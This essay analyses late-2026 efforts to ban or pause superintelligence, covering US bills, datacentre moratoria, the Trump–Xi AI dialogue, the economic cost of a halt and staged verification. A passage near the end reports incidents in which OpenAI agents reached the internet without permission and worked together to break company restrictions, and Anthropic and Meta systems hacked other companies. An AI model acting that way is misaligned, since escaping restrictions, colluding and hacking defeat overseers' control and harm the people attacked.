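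The bill defines superintelligence more loosely than Yudkowsky and Soares do. A system would qualify if it matched humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that its new model Astra might count as artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI. A court could therefore find that the ban covered a model already on sale, and the new department would then have to supervise its destruction. Legislators who only want to prevent a future danger might hesitate to vote for the bill.

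*Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026) attacks the bill but describes it in detail. During the bill's pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an AI system at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. This limit is ten times MIRI's and applies only to AI systems, so companies could keep any number of chips. A company with 100,000 H100s could pass the threshold in 28 hours, and officials would have to monitor the chips to detect this.

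Heffernan objects that companies would split their training between sites or move it abroad. His example of splitting is Microsoft linking datacentres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, but inspectors could easily find those sites, and splitting a run does not reduce its total FLOP. Moving training abroad is a more serious problem, and the bill could prevent it only through export controls and agreements that do not yet exist.

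He also argues that a threshold officials must adjust every year, as the bill requires, doesn't measure the danger. The number is indeed a proxy, but the yearly adjustment is an advantage of the bill because any fixed number would become less protective as methods improved.

Heffernan reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and are projected to hold 54 Senate seats and more than 250 of the 435 House seats. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and approving a formal treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if everyone is present. Even if every Democrat voted for a treaty banning the hardware, 13 Republicans would have to join them. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but would probably need a law to make private owners hand over their chips.

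The Democrats are also far from united. Only 12 representatives, all Democrats, have co-sponsored Casar's bill, and neither chamber has held a hearing on it. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Before the election, Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* criticised Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, for not organising a common position, and the governors of California and Pennsylvania for still supporting the industry's growth.

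The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of passing because it has bipartisan sponsors and would let most development continue. Leading senators from both parties are also negotiating a broader law that would make companies legally responsible for reducing the risks of their models. These measures might reveal dangers earlier, but a company could obey all of them and still train a superintelligence.

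### Moratoria on building datacentres

The movement against new datacentres has had much more success than the campaign against superintelligence. In August 2026 Texas, under the Republican governor Greg Abbott, froze environmental permits and grid connections for datacentres while it audited them. The bank Wells Fargo estimates that the state has 27% of the country's planned datacentre capacity. In November Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to stop all approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. New York began a one-year pause in July, and the winning candidates for governor in Georgia and Ohio had also called for moratoria.

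The research firm Cleanview counts nine states whose governors have imposed or promised a pause. Together, these states have 41% of planned American datacentre capacity. Goldman Sachs expects the pauses to be short. One analyst counts 800 to 1,000 planned datacentres nationwide and thinks about a tenth of them will not be built now.

Most of the opposition to new datacentres has little to do with superintelligence. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that American communities voted on about 45 datacentre measures in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed new datacentres in their own communities. A company could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its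 own power plant or building somewhere else.

The proposed Limits to AI Act also starts from environmental concerns. CASSE, which campaigns for an economy that does not keep growing, presented it in November in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026). The article mentions the risk of human extinction but puts much more weight on energy, water, air pollution and noise. It reports that the largest datacentres can now draw 2 gigawatts, as much as 1.6 million homes, up from 0.1 gigawatts in 2010.

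Sanders's moratorium bill combines the two concerns. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI datacentres nationwide, including any site above 20 megawatts with the power supply or cooling that dense racks of AI chips need. The moratorium would end once Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of new AI products, protecting workers' jobs, preventing higher electricity bills and letting affected communities refuse a site. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

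A moratorium would slow the growth of AI hardware, but owners of existing datacentres could still train whatever they liked. Twenty megawatts can power and cool about 14,000 H100s, which could exceed the MIRI training limit in less than a day. The largest datacentre already has several hundred thousand H100s. Turner Lee and West likewise argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that moratoria cannot replace rules that hold companies accountable.

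ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti heads, wants a global ban on superintelligence but opposes a datacentre ban in the United States alone. One of the two main reasons Leahy and Alfour give in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* is that a US-only ban would not work. Companies would put the money into better algorithms, run stronger models in their existing datacentres or build new ones in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies could also continue.

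As evidence, Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model like GPT-2, a 2019 language model, once cost $43,000 and now costs $73. They describe this as a more than five-hundredfold gain in training efficiency. But the comparison is in dollars, so part of the gain comes from cheaper and faster chips, and a limit on hardware could slow that part.

Their second reason is that a datacentre ban would be unilateral disarmament. Ordinary AI hardware is useful for weapons, science and business, so a country that gave it up alone would fall behind. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if others don't, because superintelligence would endanger that country's own government. For hardware, they propose agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, with inspections and penalties for cheating.

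An international agreement would spare the first country to adopt limits from having to trust the others to follow. But the agreement would do nothing until the United States and China both wanted it, and a national moratorium could start sooner. Whether an early start is worth the loss of leverage depends on whether China would respond by slowing down or by trying to overtake the United States. So far, Chinese officials have given little sign that China would slow down.

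### Trump, Xi and the AI dialogue

Trump's main argument against slowing AI development is that China might gain an advantage. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". He therefore accepts that AI has some risks but has so far left companies to manage them.

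He has changed his mind about AI before, most notably on selling chips to China. But a reversal here would do him more political damage, because he has made American leadership in AI one of his main aims.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that four days earlier, the two leaders had agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In the official statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

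According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but had not defined them. Bessent described a clearer result, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI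 should not carry out major military actions by itself. Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

The November exchange therefore happened, at least between the leaders, but accounts of the summit describe no rules on training, testing or chips. The military agreement could make an accidental war less likely. It would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, because a company could still train a dangerous model elsewhere even if a general approved every strike.

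At the summit, Trump also rejected global regulation that could control or hold back AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

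China has not offered to stop training larger models or to admit inspectors to its chip factories, although Xi's position sounds closer to MIRI's. He can easily ask for safety while the other side is refusing. Xi has promoted AI as a public good that countries should share, and in 2025 he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation to help them do so. Chinese companies also publish many of the best models that anyone can download. The MIRI agreement would let people keep those models but would forbid the companies from training much better ones.

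China would gain something from a halt. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, so a halt would keep the United States from using its better chips to extend its lead in AI. But Washington's veto over new chipmaking machines might make China's disadvantage in chips permanent, unless the United States offered it a better deal on manufacturing.

Some analysts doubt that Beijing wants quick results. In *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (HeadTopics, 2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen said that China's goal in this year's meetings was to drag things out and keep talking. He was speaking about the whole relationship, including trade, but the AI dialogue so far is consistent with his view. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

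### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that a halt would hurt industry and financial markets, and the sums at stake have grown since. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77% more than the year before. That is equivalent to more than 2% of annual American GDP. Nvidia earned $89 billion from datacentres in the three months to late July.

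Under the MIRI agreement, datacentre owners could still earn money by selling access to existing models. But they have built many datacentres expecting better models to bring in far more customers. If the law forbade those models, a company might have to rent out its chips at a much lower price. Its shares would fall, reducing the savings of people whose pension funds own them. Patients and scientists would also go without any new medicines and discoveries that better models would have made possible.

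These losses still look small beside a real chance of extinction. If a ten-year halt cost the United States 1% of its output every year, the total would be about $3 trillion. American agencies commonly treat a safety rule as worthwhile if it costs less than about $13 million per life saved. By that standard, the halt would have to save about 230,000 American lives on average. In a population of 340 million, permanently cutting the chance of human extinction by 0.07 percentage points would be enough. If the halt cost ten times as much, the required cut would be 0.7 points.

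Leaders who reject a halt may think that the risk of extinction is negligible, that a halt would only postpone it, or that a rival would cheat and win. Most of them are not knowingly accepting a 10% risk of extinction to protect the economy, so arguments about the economic cost will not change their minds on these points. Better evidence of the danger might persuade those who think the risk is negligible, and reliable verification might reassure those who expect a rival to cheat.

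This calculation also leaves out politicians' reasons to oppose a halt. Investors would lose money in the first week, while nobody could ever prove that the halt had prevented a disaster. A leader who saved humanity by stopping a superintelligence would probably get little credit for it and be blamed for the resulting recession.

### Preparing for limits without imposing them

Some policy researchers want governments to prepare for limits without adopting them yet. Tim Fist and Saif Khan, for example, want governments to develop verification methods and decide on thresholds. Such preparation would cost far less than a halt, and people who disagree about the danger could support it. Negotiators will need working verification whatever limit they eventually choose, and engineers may take years to make it reliable.

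But waiting is also risky, because more capable models are harder to monitor, as Scher and colleagues warn, and every year would add millions of chips that somebody might hide. A threshold also protects no one until it is binding. The disagreement is mostly about how much warning governments would get. They could prepare now and impose the limits later if AI became dangerous gradually and visibly, but if automated research produced a sudden jump, they might still be debating when it happened.

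Other programmes would require even less. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States and China share ways of testing models and making them safe. It argues that the United States could learn from China, which already requires companies to register and test their models and has not dramatically slowed innovation. Such sharing is probably the easiest form of cooperation to achieve, because it is close to what Bessent said he expected from the dialogue and neither country would have to give up chips or delay a product.

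The Center for American Progress wants the American and Chinese governments to create more time for safety research, which it considers scarcer than money, energy or chips. The United States might be able to create some of that time alone. mtslive points out that the case for global coordination rests on the fear that China would overtake a slower America, and asks whether that fear is justified when only the United States can produce a frontier model. If Chinese companies are some months behind, the United States may be able to slow down briefly without being overtaken, but a lead of months would not be enough for a halt lasting decades.

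Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that ordinary safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. This is a good reply to people who reject all regulation because of China, but it has little bearing on the MIRI agreement, which would stop the race on purpose.

### The first steps of a staged agreement

AI Frontiers argues that governments could already use inspectors to enforce an international slowdown and that the main obstacle is political. This is probably right for a slowdown at a few large companies. Governments have also taken some steps that resemble parts of the MIRI agreement, which Scher and colleagues propose introducing in stages, starting with transparency.

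| Part of an eventual agreement | What governments had done by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Warning each other about incidents | The United States and China had agreed to set up a channel |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent had expected an exchange; no published result |
| Supervising developers of large models | The EU had special duties from 10²⁵ FLOP; China registered and tested models |
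| Registering existing chips | Nothing comparable to Article V |
| Tracking new chips | The United States required reports on some exports |
| Checking what chips are doing | Small trials, some with government money |
| Capping training or unmonitored chips | Bills in Congress, none of them law |

Governments took most of these steps for other reasons. The United States tracks exported chips to keep China behind, so the tracking does not build trust between the two countries and may reduce it. The records and software could still be useful later, because officials would already know where chips had gone.

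The incident channel is the only step in the table that the United States and China have taken together. An exchange of chip inventories would be a more convincing sign of progress, as would a trial in which American and Chinese inspectors visited one datacentre in each country. Either step could be taken without a cap and could show how much access the governments would allow.

### What could change the odds

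Many supporters of a ban expect governments to act once the danger becomes obvious. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes the usual version of this idea, in which the US government realises that AI could end humanity and proposals such as a treaty with China suddenly become politically possible.

The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of whether governments will adopt such limits. In July, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet without permission, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break restrictions the company had set. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. By early September, Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that their systems had hacked other companies. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders used these events as its main argument for the ban.

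The incidents gave legislators a reason to write bills, and AI companies made new promises within weeks. But Congress didn't pass the ban, and Trump responded with a voluntary accord. The incidents' effect on public opinion is hard to measure because large majorities already wanted caution in the Fox News poll seven months before the July incident.

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, so a deadly disaster might have a much larger effect. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, countries agreed on a convention to notify each other of such accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Both times, governments quickly agreed to share information but kept their reactors and missiles. The United States and China have already agreed to something similar for AI, so a disaster would have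 to push them much further to produce a ban.

A disaster could also make governments race harder to develop AI. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. If someone used a Chinese model to attack an American power grid, many Americans would want stronger AI of their own. If a company accidentally lost control of its own model, that would be better evidence for a ban, because the same could happen in any country.

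Job losses might do more than an accident to build a large movement. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. Mass unemployment could bring truck drivers and office workers into the same campaign as people who fear extinction. But governments could respond with taxes, benefits or limits on replacing workers, without restricting the training of new models.

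A cap by the end of 2028 would require Trump to change his mind, China to accept inspections and limits, and the two countries to finish negotiations and pass the necessary laws in about two years. As rough guesses, the first might have a 10% chance, and the second and third 30% each if the earlier steps happened. The combined chance would be a little under 1%.

A disaster that frightened both governments would raise all three chances. If each rose to 50%, their combined probability would be about 12%. Trump's successor, elected in 2028, could also be more willing to negotiate, but would take office in January 2029 and would still need Chinese agreement and votes in Congress.
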